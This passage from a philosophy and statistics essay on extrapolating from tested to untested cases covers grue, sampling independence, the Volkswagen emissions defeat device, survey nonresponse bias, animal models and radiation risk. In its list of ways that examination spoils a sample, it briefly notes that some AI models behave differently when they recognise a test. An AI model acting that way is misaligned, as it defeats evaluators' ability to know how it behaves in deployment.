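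Thorn and Schurz reply with the example of Tamara, who sorts stones with a sensor that detects grue, in Goodman's dated sense. She doesn't know today's date. The sensor finds that all her emeralds are grue. Then someone tells her that the date in the definition has only just arrived, and she works out that her emeralds, examined before it, must be green. Her belief that they are green depends on her belief that they were examined before that date, a property she can't project. Her belief that they are grue came straight from the sensor. Warren's rule would therefore let her project "grue" but not "green", which is backwards. A condition based on where beliefs came from seems to give different results for people with different senses, even when the emeralds are the same.

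For untestable cases, the requirement about reach matters more than any of these puzzles. No method of picking emeralds today could pick one that will form in a million years, so conclusions about future emeralds appear to violate it. Warren offers two replies. The first is that we never drew such conclusions from counting alone, but partly from an explanation of why emeralds are green. The second is that we should read "could have picked" broadly enough to include distant places and times.

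The generous reading is harmless for emeralds, since nobody thinks their colour depends on the century. It is less harmless for a reactor accident or a thousand-year flood, where the question is whether the untestable cases resemble the tested ones. If the first reply is right, successful tests can support a conclusion about an untestable case only when combined with some understanding of how the system works.

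### Counting the arrangements

In *Random Emeralds*, Neth uses independence to explain why "all grue" should start with a low probability, which Sober's analysis leaves unexplained. Suppose someone will draw emeralds at random, so that each is equally likely to come up at any point in the order. Suppose also that learning which emeralds are green would tell her nothing about when each will come up. Then her beliefs about green are exchangeable, meaning she considers any two orders with the same number of green emeralds equally probable.

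Take ten emeralds, and let "all grue" mean that the first five drawn are green and the last five are blue. Five green and five blue emeralds can be drawn in 252 colour orders, all equally probable, so the grue order has a probability of at most 1/252. It reaches that limit only if she is certain of getting exactly five of each colour. With five green emeralds followed by 45 blue ones, the limit falls below one in two million. "All green" has no such limit, because ten green emeralds can be drawn in only one colour order.

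For example, with four emeralds, Laplace's uniform prior gives "all green" a probability of 1/5 and "two green, then two blue" a probability of 1/30. After the first two emeralds turn out green, these probabilities rise to 3/5 and 1/10. The odds are six to one before and after, as Sober's argument requires, but here the uniform prior provides a reason for them.

Neth's notion of independence is stricter than Moreland's, as it must be to rule out grue. If our examiner of 10,000 emeralds believes they are all the same colour, and thinks green and blue equally likely, learning that one particular emerald is grue doesn't change how likely she thinks it is to be in her sample. Grue therefore passes Moreland's test. But a complete list of the grue emeralds would reveal her sample. If it has 1,000 entries, they are her sample, and if it has 9,000, her sample is everything else. Neth requires that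 even the complete list give no information about which emeralds are in the sample.

Thorn and Schurz also combine random sampling with a kind of independence, which requires that a thing's intrinsic properties (those that don't concern its relations to other things) stay the same whichever things are in the sample. In their simulations, a computer repeatedly drew 100 things from 10,000. For a green-like property, the share in the sample differed from the share in the whole group by just under four percentage points on average, at worst. For a grue-like property, the error reached 99 points when everything was green, because the whole sample was grue and only 1% of the group was.

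### What a believer in grue can say

A believer in grue can reply that projection does need independence, but that grue is the independent property. She says that if nobody had examined the emerald in the jeweller's tray, it would still have been grue, and therefore blue. Adina Roskies and Christopher Dorst have both pressed versions of this objection. If each side can defend its projections with its own claims about what would have happened, such claims seem unable to decide between them.

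Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, replies that the believer in grue must mean one of two things by "would have been". She may mean what everyone else means. Then she is claiming that an emerald's colour depends on whether anyone looks at it. That is a claim about physics, and everything we know about light and minerals counts against it. We gained that knowledge by explaining many kinds of observations over a long time, so using it here doesn't assume the point at issue.

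Or she may agree about all the physical facts but judge differently which imaginary situations are most like the real one. To her, a world in which this emerald is unexamined and blue is more like ours than one in which it is unexamined and green. Warren answers that she has then changed the meaning of "would", and that the change will lead her to make false predictions. Suppose her version of grue uses 2020 as its date. She predicts that an emerald first dug up after 2020 will be blue, then looks at it and sees that it is green.

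Neth answers the same objection in terms of probability. If grue were exchangeable, the argument from counting would put a limit on "all green" instead. He replies with an example of two emeralds, with "grue" meaning green if drawn first and blue if drawn second, and "bleen" meaning the reverse. Two green emeralds then come up as grue followed by bleen, and two blue ones as bleen followed by grue. Anyone who treats grue as exchangeable must therefore consider two green emeralds exactly as likely as two blue ones, which random drawing does not require. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that both are blue and a 40% chance that both are green. Learning that a certain emerald is grue raises the chance that it was drawn second from 50% to 60%, while learning that it is green leaves the chance at 50%.

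She can still insist that green is the property that predicts the order of a random draw. Neth compares this to believing in magic, which is fair for emeralds, but claims of the same form are often sensible. For example, someone might say that a restaurant kitchen's cleanliness depended on the inspection, because it would have been dirtier if no inspector had been coming. Warren's first reply works against the believer in grue because we know a lot about emeralds. We know much less about how an unfamiliar machine, or a person under unusual pressure, would behave with nobody watching.

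A more serious worry is that to judge a property independent of examination, we seem to need to know what unexamined cases are like, which is what we were trying to find out. Schramm (2014), in *Evidence, Hypothesis, and Grue*, largely avoids this problem with a weaker requirement. An observation counts as significant evidence only for someone who accepts that the thing would have been the same unobserved. Nobody can consistently accept this about both green and grue, so at most one of the two hypotheses is confirmed. But this doesn't show which one a person should accept. Neth leaves open what justifies beliefs about independence, and suggests that perhaps nothing deeper does.

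We can't establish a sample's independence from the sample alone, but we need to know less about the unexamined cases than this worry suggests. Warren imagines using an enormous net to fish assorted objects out of a drained swimming pool. From the sizes of the pool and the net, we can work out that the net could have picked up anything in the pool, without knowing the colour of any object left in it. The diner could likewise have asked a waiter how lobsters get to the table. These judgments rely on earlier inductions about nets and waiters, so they don't answer Hume, but the defenders of independence don't claim to answer him. The method works badly when nobody understands the process that separates the examined cases from the rest.

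### Familiar words and natural kinds

Other philosophers look for the fault in the word "grue" itself. Goodman's own answer was entrenchment: people have often projected "green" and hardly ever "grue". Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, appealed to an inborn sense of which things belong together, which groups green things with other green things. These answers explain why jewellers don't expect emeralds to be grue, and we may need them to rule out properties made by stringing descriptions together. Thorn and Schurz found that natural properties support more reliable projections when samples are small, but they also point out that we can sensibly project unnatural ones, such as having been born in France, from a random sample of a group. Neither answer explains why the diner's inference fails, since "red" is as entrenched as "green" and lobsters are as natural a kind as emeralds. Scorzato (2025),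 in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, says that no answer has won general agreement in the 70 years since Goodman's book, and proposes ranking theories by how complex their assumptions are once we specify what we can measure directly.

### How examination spoils a sample

Outside philosophy, nobody needs an invented word to break the independence condition. Ordinary processes do it in several ways:

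- Selection: the route by which cases reach the examiner favours those with the property, as cooking did with the lobsters.
- Survival: cases without the property disappear first, so the Roman bridges still standing make Roman builders look better than they were.
- Change caused by observation: the examination alters the thing, as a cold thermometer cools a spoonful of soup.
- Performance: the thing examined, or whoever made it, responds to the examination, as a kitchen does for an inspector and some AI models do when they recognise a test.

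Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-documented case of a product behaving differently when tested. Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and American law limits how much a new car may produce. In the official laboratory test, the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised this test. The software monitored the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. On rollers, a car can speed up and slow down for many minutes without anyone turning the wheel, which hardly ever happens on a road. When the readings matched the test, the software ran the emission controls fully. At other times it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Nearly half a million cars in the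 United States had the software, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million worldwide did.

These cars were, in effect, clean only when tested. Jackson's question gives the right answer for every one of them, because a car that passed on the rollers would not have been clean off them. But no number of laboratory tests could have revealed this, however carefully regulators sampled the cars. Even if they had drawn cars by lot from every dealer in the country, each would have passed, because the misleading results came from how the cars were tested, not how they were chosen.

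In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators tested the updated cars and found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted what it had done only when regulators refused to approve its 2016 models. Regulators could catch the company because it had always been possible to test emissions in ordinary driving, even though this hadn't been done.

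## Can the tested cases reveal that the untested ones differ?

If Volkswagen's cars rigged to cheat were as likely to pass the laboratory test as compliant ones, a pass was no evidence of whether a car was rigged. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of how probable the evidence is under each. Here the ratio is one, so even ten thousand passes would give a regulator no reason to become more or less suspicious.

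This puts a cap on how confident anyone can become. Suppose an engineer is 90% confident that the untestable cases behave like the tested ones. If they don't, she has no idea what they will do, so she gives each a 50% chance of success. Either way, she expects the same results from her tests. After a very long run of successes, she is practically certain that cases of the tested kind succeed, and her confidence in an untestable case is

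0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

Her confidence approaches the cap quickly. If she uses Laplace's rule of succession for the tested kind, her confidence in an untestable case is 87.5% after ten successes, 94.1% after a hundred and 94.9% after a thousand. Another million tests would add about a tenth of a point. If she could raise her confidence that the two kinds are alike from 90% to 99%, the cap would rise to 99.5%, but she can't do that by running more of the same tests.

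Her 95% is also less reassuring if she depends on several untestable machines at once, because if she is wrong about one, she is probably wrong about all of them. If ten machines each failed 5% of the time, independently of one another, the chance of five or more failing would be less than one in 10,000. She has to put that chance at about 6%, so installing spares protects her much less than the 95% suggests.

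The cap holds only if both hypotheses predict the same test results. Suppose Volkswagen's software had failed to recognise one laboratory test in a hundred, and the car had failed every test the software missed. A cheating car would then have had only a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. A regulator who initially put the chance of cheating at 10% could have lowered that estimate to about 0.5% after 300 passes. More tests are worth running when the suspected difference would sometimes show up in them.

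### Blanks in the data

Statisticians have the same problem whenever part of a data set is missing. Suppose a survey asks lawyers for their salaries and some leave the question blank. The salaries are "missing at random" if, among lawyers who match in everything the survey did record, leaving the question blank is unrelated to salary. They are "missing not at random" if the two are still related among those lawyers, perhaps because the best-paid partners prefer not to say what they earn. Answering the question corresponds to being examined, so the independence condition fails when salaries are missing not at random.

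Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that the observed data can't show whether the untested cases differ. For any model in which the data are missing not at random, there is another in which they are missing at random and which fits the observed data equally well. The two models differ only in what they predict for the missing values. Suppose that 60 lawyers out of 100 answer a survey, and that 30 of them earn more than £100,000. Those 60 answers would be the same whether half of the other 40 earn that much or all of them do.

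People can sometimes tell from a sample that something is missing from it. If a chart of soldiers' heights falls away smoothly on the tall side but stops abruptly at 160 centimetres on the short side, the army has probably been turning shorter men away. But anyone who concludes this must already know, from some other source, that heights in a population don't stop abruptly.

### Assuming nothing about the rest

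The economist Charles Manski has spent much of his career asking what we can still conclude if we assume nothing about the cases we haven't seen. Suppose inspectors have examined 60% of a group, and 99% of those cases are good. Let u be the unknown proportion of good cases among the remaining 40%. The overall rate is then

0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × u

Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate lies between 59.4% and 99.4%. The 40-point gap between these bounds equals the share of cases that nobody has examined, and it is the same whether the inspectors have seen 600 cases or six million. The bounds don't narrow the range of u, the rate among the unexamined cases themselves.

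Survey researchers had considered such bounds by the 1950s and mostly given up on them as too wide to use. Horowitz and Manski (1995) revived the idea, arguing that a survey with missing answers can usually supply only bounds, unless its analysts make untestable assumptions about the people who didn't reply.

A 2024 election poll shows why researchers gave up on the bounds and why they are still worth calculating. That summer, callers for the New York Times and Siena College tried to reach more than 113,000 voters, of whom 1,532 took part. Among those who chose between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, 54.4% preferred Trump. The conventional margin of error for a poll of that size is 2.5 points. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) recalculated the result without assuming anything about the 98.6% who hadn't answered. The new estimate for Trump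 was 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points, and an unlimited number of interviews at the same response rate would not have narrowed that margin.

The calculation shows how much of a poll's apparent precision comes from assumptions, even though nobody believes the worst case, in which practically every silent voter supports the same candidate. If the pollster assumes that Trump's support among the silent voters is between 30% and 70%, the margin of error falls to 19.7 points. If the pollster instead assumes that their support for him matches that of the people who answered, or is up to ten points lower, the estimate becomes 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1, and Trump no longer leads. Biden withdrew from the race later that month, so no election tested these figures.

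### How little bias it takes

The worst-case bounds allow for any amount of bias. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for the error that a particular amount produces:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the sample's average minus the population's. f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the outcome's standard deviation, which measures how much the outcome varies across the population. The correlation ρ, between −1 and 1, measures how strongly being in the sample goes with having a high outcome. It is zero if members with high outcomes are as likely to be in the sample as the others.

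The formula holds however the sample was collected, because it is only algebra. Each member of the population has an outcome G and a number R, which is 1 if the member is in the sample and 0 otherwise. The sample average of G is the population average of R × G, divided by f. The sample average minus the population average of G is therefore the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the middle term of the formula.

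Meng's main example is the American presidential election of 2016. He guessed that all the late polls together had reached about 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. Suppose that half of the electorate supports Trump, and that 0.95% of his supporters answer a poll, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. That tiny reluctance makes ρ about −0.005. With f at 0.01, the middle term is 9.95, and σ is 0.5 for an evenly split vote, so the error is

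−0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5 ≈ −0.025

The polls would therefore understate Trump's support by 2.5 percentage points, which is the typical error of a random sample of 400 people. But the usual margin of error for 2.3 million answers is less than a tenth of a point, so an analyst who treated them as a random sample would be almost certain of a wrong figure. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

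A much larger sample doesn't necessarily help. If half of all eligible voters answered, about 115 million people, a correlation of 0.05 would still cause an error of 2.5 points. Random sampling works well because it keeps the correlation to around 0.00005 in a population of about 230 million.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample, because every member has the same value of R. If analysts could, they could also calculate the error and subtract it. Meng got his figure of −0.005 by comparing a large 2016 survey with the votes people later cast.

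### Two cases where the truth came out

Like election results, the American vaccination campaign of 2021 provided an outside check on survey samples, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting doses while several organisations were asking people whether they had received one. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared the CDC's count with three online surveys of adults. A survey run by the research group Delphi with Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000 every two weeks, and a panel run by Axios and Ipsos collected about 1,000 a week.

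By the middle of May, the Facebook survey was overestimating the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points, and Household Pulse by 14. The small Axios–Ipsos panel was 4.2 points too high. The official count was imperfect, but even if it was off by 5%, the Facebook survey was still at least 14 points too high. In April, a week of Facebook responses was less informative than a random sample of ten people. By Meng's formula, a correlation of only about 0.01 between responding and being vaccinated is enough to produce a 17-point error in a survey of that size.

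The Facebook survey recruited people who were active on Facebook, and its organisers didn't adjust the results for education or race. Its share of people without a college degree was nearly 20 percentage points too low, and it had about half as many Black and Asian respondents as it should have had. People in the underrepresented groups were less likely to report being vaccinated, but that can explain only part of the error, because the Census Bureau did adjust for both education and race, and its survey was still more than ten points too high in late May.

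Such adjustments give extra weight to respondents from underrepresented groups. They work if the people in each group who answer resemble those who don't, that is, if the answers are missing at random. Here they probably weren't. Bradley and colleagues suspect that politics was partly responsible, since party allegiance was correlated with both vaccination and willingness to answer surveys. Household Pulse also invited only people for whom the Bureau had an email address or mobile number, which it had for about 81% of the households on its address list. Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to members who had no internet at home.

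*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that the pattern also appeared in India. The international version of the Facebook survey, with a typical sample of 25,000, overestimated vaccination there by 37 points on average, while a conventional survey of about 2,700 people overestimated it by 14 points.

This problem can affect careful experiments as well as surveys, which only record whoever turns up. The American company Opower posted letters to households comparing their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to save. It tested almost every programme with a randomised trial, choosing by lot which households received letters. By February 2013 it had started 111 such trials, covering 8.6 million households.

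Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, tested how well data from the first ten trials could have predicted the savings in the other 101. Electricity use fell by about 1.7% in the first ten. The predictions based on them were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, when the average saving at the later sites was 1.26%, even after he adjusted for differences in the later households, such as home size and heating type. Prediction should have been fairly easy, because the ten sites were spread around the country and included 508,000 households. In a national programme, the error would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

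One of the adjustments made the prediction worse. Homes with electric heating had saved more in the first ten trials, and the later sites had more of these homes, so Allcott's calculation implied that the later sites would save more.

Among the first eleven sites, the smallest saving was 1.34%. If the sites had come in random order, each later site would have had an 11 in 12 chance of saving more than that. Only 33 of the next 100 saved at least 1.34%.

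The early sites saved more for ordinary reasons. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were keener to sign up, and their customers also responded more to the letters. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until others had shown that the letters worked, and then got smaller savings. Within a single utility, managers often started with the heaviest users, who had the most to save, and later extended the programme to everyone else. Each of the ten trials accurately measured the effect on its own households, but together they were a misleading guide to the effect on the rest. The utility characteristics that Allcott could measure accounted for just under a third of the decline in savings from earlier sites to later ones.

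Allcott cites a similar problem in medicine from the 1990s. Two large trials of an operation to clear the main artery in the neck accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The trials went well and the operation became nearly twice as common. Researchers then found that death rates were significantly higher at hospitals that had not taken part, and that some patients there might have done better with drugs.

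### What partial evidence can do

A trend among tested cases as they approach the boundary gives some evidence about the untested ones. Opower's savings fell by about 0.17 percentage points for each year later a site started, which is a reason to expect smaller savings from the utilities that hadn't yet joined. Allcott used the measured differences between utilities to estimate that a national programme would save $1.45 billion in its first year. Applying the average from the 111 trials gave $1.80 billion, and he warns that unmeasured differences may have biased even the lower figure. Pollsters can similarly compare people who answer the first call with people who answer only the fifth.

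This kind of reasoning assumes that the trend continues across the boundary. A rope that stretches a little further with each added weight gives some warning of where it will break, but a pane of glass may give none. Volkswagen's software would also have produced no trend as long as it still recognised the test. The reasoning also assumes that the trend is real. The Facebook survey's estimate was only a few points too high in January 2021 but 17 points too high in May, so it exaggerated both the pace and the level of vaccination.

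If the unexamined cases are merely difficult or expensive to reach, it is usually worth examining a few of them. In the earlier example, inspectors examined 60% of a group and found 99% of those cases good. Suppose they now draw 100 cases at random from the other 40% and manage to examine 90, of which 85 are good. Ten cases remain unknown, so between 85 and 95 of the 100 are good. Leaving aside sampling error, which could shift these figures by a few points, the overall rate is between 93.4% and 97.4%. The 90 difficult inspections have narrowed the range of possible overall rates from 40 points to four, which further inspections of easy cases could not have done.

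The inspectors need to choose the 100 at random, because choosing the most accessible ones would repeat the original mistake on a smaller scale. The effort of reaching a case also must not change it. People who answer a survey after ten calls and a cash payment may answer differently than they otherwise would have. For trials, Allcott similarly recommends that researchers pursue reluctant partners or draw sites at random from everywhere the programme might go. Random selection is impossible for some untested cases, such as the floods of the next thousand years.

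That leaves the record of past extrapolations of the same kind. The engineer needs a basis for her 90% confidence that untestable cases resemble tested ones, and she might look up how often similar extrapolations have held. If 18 out of 20 did, the rule of succession gives 19/22, or about 86%, and the cap on her confidence falls to 93%. Meng similarly suggests using the correlations revealed by past elections as a guide to the next one.

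Judging an extrapolation by how past ones turned out assumes that whatever made them succeed or fail is still at work, and it may not be. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 German surveys with the official vaccination rate for people aged 18 to 59. Seven of the eight surveys that began between February and June 2021 gave figures that were too low. An analyst might reasonably have adjusted the next surveys upwards, but at least 23 of the 26 later surveys were already too high, so the adjustment would have made nearly all of them worse.

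A record of past extrapolations, like an expert's track record, includes only those that somebody could eventually check. An engineer may be able to find out how well short corrosion tests predicted the condition of copper after fifty years, but nobody has a record of how well fifty years of corrosion predict the next 100,000.

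## Can knowing how something works carry a conclusion past the tests?

Posiva doesn't need to see copper last 100,000 years if it understands well enough why copper lasts. By standard chemistry, copper corrodes readily in the presence of oxygen but hardly at all in water without it, and the groundwater around a sealed repository should soon lose the oxygen that the builders let in. The main threat after that is sulphide, which has to seep through the clay to reach the canisters, and chemists can measure how slowly it does so. If this account is right, conditions around the copper will be much the same in the year 90,000 as in the year 900. The engineers are then relying on an explanation of their corrosion readings, and can use it to work out what would have to change for predictions based on those readings to be wrong.

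### Bismuth and wax

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences with exactly the same form. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Chemistry books report the melting points of elements after measurements on a few samples, but anyone who relied on the inference about wax would soon be wrong. John Stuart Mill thought that explaining why a few cases are sometimes enough, and sometimes nowhere near enough, would solve the problem of induction.

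Norton explains this with a fact about chemistry. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, though some elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which melt at different temperatures. Norton calls the fact that justifies an induction its material postulate.

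Norton argues that restricting the general rule to uniform groups would not save it, because nobody can define "uniform" for every subject at once. The definition must either mention particular facts, such as those about bismuth, or just mean "a group for which the rule works". He concludes that no rule of induction is both universal and useful, and that people make their inductions safer by learning more facts about the subject. An engineer could also exceed the cap on her confidence in an untestable case by finding out what the tested property depends on.

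She also needs to know about the surrounding conditions. Emerick and Hildebrand, in *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds*, adapt an example of Goodman's in which every man in a room so far has been a third son. Normally this is no guide to whether the next man who comes in will be one. If the room is reserved for the Society for Third Sons, it is a very good guide, but only while the society has the room. Copper's expansion when heated depends on far fewer conditions, so it holds in many more places. Emerick and Hildebrand argue that we may extend a pattern to a new case only if we can explain why it has held so far and have reason to think similar conditions hold in the new case.

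This seems too strict for everyday purposes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and they were surely justified in expecting it to relieve the next headache. But the next patient was much like the previous ones. An explanation matters more as the new case becomes less like the old ones, and for an untestable case there may be little else to rely on.

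Norton's critics doubt that facts alone can justify inductions. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) argues that the main disputes about induction concern which standards and aims to adopt, and that the facts of a case don't settle those. Richard Dawid describes inductions that seem reasonable even though no local fact appears to support them, a challenge Peden (2021) examines in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*

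A more practical difficulty is that, on Norton's account, the facts justify an induction even if the person making it doesn't know them. Someone deciding whether to trust a dam does need to know the facts, and she or somebody else must have learned them by induction. Chemists, for example, concluded that elements are uniform from the elements they had examined. Their conclusion about the next piece of bismuth therefore rests on evidence from other elements too. If they were wrong about elements in general, thousands of experiments on other substances would probably have gone wrong. But all of those experiments were also on cases that somebody could test.

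### Samples and kinds

*Lessons from the Scientific Butchery* (Slater and Borghini 2011) summarises Peter Godfrey-Smith's argument that philosophers have confused two ways of generalising. In the first, an investigator infers the make-up of a whole group from a sample. The sample has to be broad and random, but the group need not be a natural kind, so a pollster can learn about everyone whose surname begins with K in this way. In the second, the investigator establishes that one property depends on another, as a melting point depends on which element a thing is made of. This method does require a natural kind, but the number of samples is irrelevant in principle, and a single one may be enough.

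Generalizing from a random sample and generalizing from membership in a kind can both be justified, according to Godfrey-Smith's own summary in *Online Papers*, but what philosophers usually call induction is neither. For example, someone who generalizes about the colour of ravens from those she has seen counts them as if she were sampling, but she takes whichever ravens turn up. She also relies on their all being one species without having found out whether a raven's colour depends on its species.

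Only reasoning from kinds can support a conclusion about an untestable case, since no random sample can include the year 90,000. The conclusion then depends on knowing what else affects the property. For example, bismuth's melting point falls under high pressure, to below 200°C at about 17,000 atmospheres. A chemist who melted ten thousand samples on an ordinary laboratory bench would get 271°C every time, and melting ten thousand more would not reveal the effect of pressure. But she could have predicted that pressure would lower the melting point if she knew that bismuth, like water, expands when it freezes. Pressure favours the liquid because it takes up less room than the solid.

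### From animals to people

Medicine depends on extrapolating from animals to people, a much longer step than the one from bench to high pressure. Claude Bernard, who founded experimental medicine in the nineteenth century, believed that drugs and poisons have the same effects on people as on animals, apart from differences of degree. LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, disagree. They accept that animals are a good source of ideas about people, but argue that to test such an idea on an animal, researchers must be confident that the animal and the person don't differ in any way that affects the result.

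LaFollette and Shanks point out that organs can do the same job by different means. Birds and mammals both fill their blood with oxygen, but air flows through a bird's lungs in one direction, while mammals breathe it in and out. Mammals get rid of phenol, a poison, by attaching sulphate or glucuronic acid to it, so that it dissolves more easily in water. People use sulphate for 80% of the phenol and glucuronic acid for 12%, while rats use them for 45% and 40%. Pigs use glucuronic acid for 95%, but cats can barely use it.

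In cancer tests, even closely related species like rats and mice gave the same result for only 70% of substances. For cancers at particular sites in the body, the figure was 51%. If half of all substances caused cancer in each species, and the results in one were unrelated to those in the other, the two would still agree 50% of the time. So 70% agreement shows some relationship, but one too weak for mouse results to reliably predict rat results, let alone human ones.

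To establish that an animal has no relevant differences from people, a researcher would have to compare how a substance works in each. But if she already knew how it works in people, she wouldn't need the animal. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this the extrapolator's circle, and Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, sees similar problems in research on language models. According to *Models and mechanisms*, researchers have to explain both how an extrapolation can be sound even though the animal differs from people in relevant ways, and how they can tell that an animal is suitable with only limited knowledge of people.

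Steel replies in *Across the Boundaries* (2007) with a method he calls comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the chain of events in the animal, from the dose to the disease. They then use what biologists already know to pick out the stages where people are likely to differ from the animal, and compare only those. They can often skip the early stages too, because if the whole effect passes through a later stage, any earlier difference that matters should show up there.

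Steel's example is aflatoxin, a poison made by a mould that grows on peanuts and maize. It causes liver cancer in rats, but mice tolerate far more of it. In both animals, liver enzymes turn the poison into a reactive form that binds to DNA, and other enzymes neutralise that form. Mice are much better at neutralising it. Researchers can study these stages in human liver tissue without giving anyone cancer, and people turn out to process aflatoxin more like rats. That was a reason to extrapolate from rats rather than mice. The researchers had to know something about people to make this comparison, but they didn't already have to know whether aflatoxin gives people cancer.

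This seems a fair answer to the circle when biologists have a good idea of where species differ. It is less promising for social policy. Khosrowi argues in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that economists' methods for carrying a result from one population to another need so much information about the new population that economists who had it could work out the effect there directly. He doubts that Steel's method will help them much. Allcott's adjustment for electric heating, which made his prediction worse, shows the problem. To adjust correctly, he would have needed to know how electric heating affected savings at the later sites, which he could learn only by running trials there.

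### A drug that was safe in monkeys

A drug trial in London in March 2006 went wrong even though the developers had compared monkeys and people at an obvious stage in the drug's action. The German company TeGenero hoped to treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis with TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells called T cells by attaching to their CD28 receptors. It tested the drug on macaques because the part of CD28 where the antibody attaches is the same in macaques and people. The monkeys tolerated it well. The company then chose a dose for human volunteers that was 500 times smaller, relative to body weight, than one that had been safe in monkeys.

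Suntharalingam and colleagues (2006), in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412*, report that all six men who received the antibody had a violent immune reaction within about 90 minutes. Within a day, all six were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys, but they survived. Two other volunteers, who had received a placebo, were unharmed.

Eastwood and colleagues (2010) later traced the difference to one group of T cells. In people these cells carry the receptor CD28. Macaques have the same receptor, but not on these cells, so the antibody had nothing on them to attach to. Ordinary laboratory tests on human blood cells also failed to reveal the danger, because the antibody was floating in liquid. When researchers dried it onto plastic instead, the cells released large amounts of the inflammatory signals that had made the men ill.

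The 500-fold margin would have been generous if Bernard had been right and people had differed from monkeys only in degree, but it didn't protect the volunteers from a reaction that monkeys couldn't have. In 2007, European regulators issued new guidance that advised developers of high-risk drugs to consider the smallest dose expected to have any effect in people, and to leave time between dosing one volunteer and the next. In the London trial, the staff had given all six men the drug before the first fell ill.

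*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen et al., 2024) estimated how often animal results carry over to people by combining 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 human diseases. Of the treatments tested in animals, half went on to some study in people, 40% reached a randomised trial, and 5% won regulatory approval. But positive findings in animal and human studies agreed 86% of the time.

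These figures conflict less than they seem to. A treatment can fail to win approval because it has side effects, because it works no better than an existing drug, or because nobody will pay for a large trial, so animals and people respond alike more often than the 5% suggests. The 86% is probably too high, since it covers only treatments that somebody thought worth trying in people, and small early trials often give encouraging results that larger ones don't confirm. Nobody knows how the other half, which were never tried in people, would have done. Roughly one in ten of the treatments tried in people won approval, so success in animals is a good reason to run a cautious human trial but can't replace it.

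### Very small doses of radiation

Drug developers can usually run that trial in the end, but regulators who set limits on radiation have to rely on extrapolation for much longer. Studies of survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have shown that large doses cause cancer. The public mostly receives doses hundreds of times smaller, at which any effect is too slight to measure directly, as Weinberg's calculation about mice illustrated. Most regulators therefore use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the extra risk is proportional to the dose down to zero.

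Other curves fit the high-dose evidence about as well. In a made-up example, a dose of one gray (a unit of absorbed radiation) raises the cancer death rate by 50%. The table compares a proportional effect with one that starts above a threshold of 0.1 gray and then rises in a straight line.

| Dose in grays | Increase if proportional | Increase with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 106% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
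| 0.5 | 25% | 22% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | none |

A study would have to be very precise to tell these curves apart at the three higher doses. At the lowest dose, about that of an abdominal CT scan, one curve implies some extra deaths among millions of patients and the other implies none.

Biologists know a good deal about how radiation causes cancer, but this hasn't settled whether the straight line holds at low doses. A single ray can break both strands of a cell's DNA, and the number of such hits is proportional to the dose, which favours the straight line. But cells repair most breaks, and many badly damaged cells die before they can become cancerous. If these defences work better when there is less damage, small doses may do less harm than the straight line implies, or even none. In 2005 the French academies of science and medicine doubted the straight line at low doses for reasons of this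 kind, while a committee of the US National Academies endorsed it. Both knew about the breaks and the repairs, but neither had a reliable measure of how the two balance at low doses.

Better evidence has come from following more people for longer. The INWORKS study covers 309,932 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, most of whom wore badges that recorded their exposure. Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*, report that 28,089 of them had died of solid cancers, which exclude cancers of the blood and related tissues. The death rate from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray (90% confidence interval 27% to 77%). For total doses below 0.1 gray, the increase per gray was about twice as large, though the estimate was less precise.

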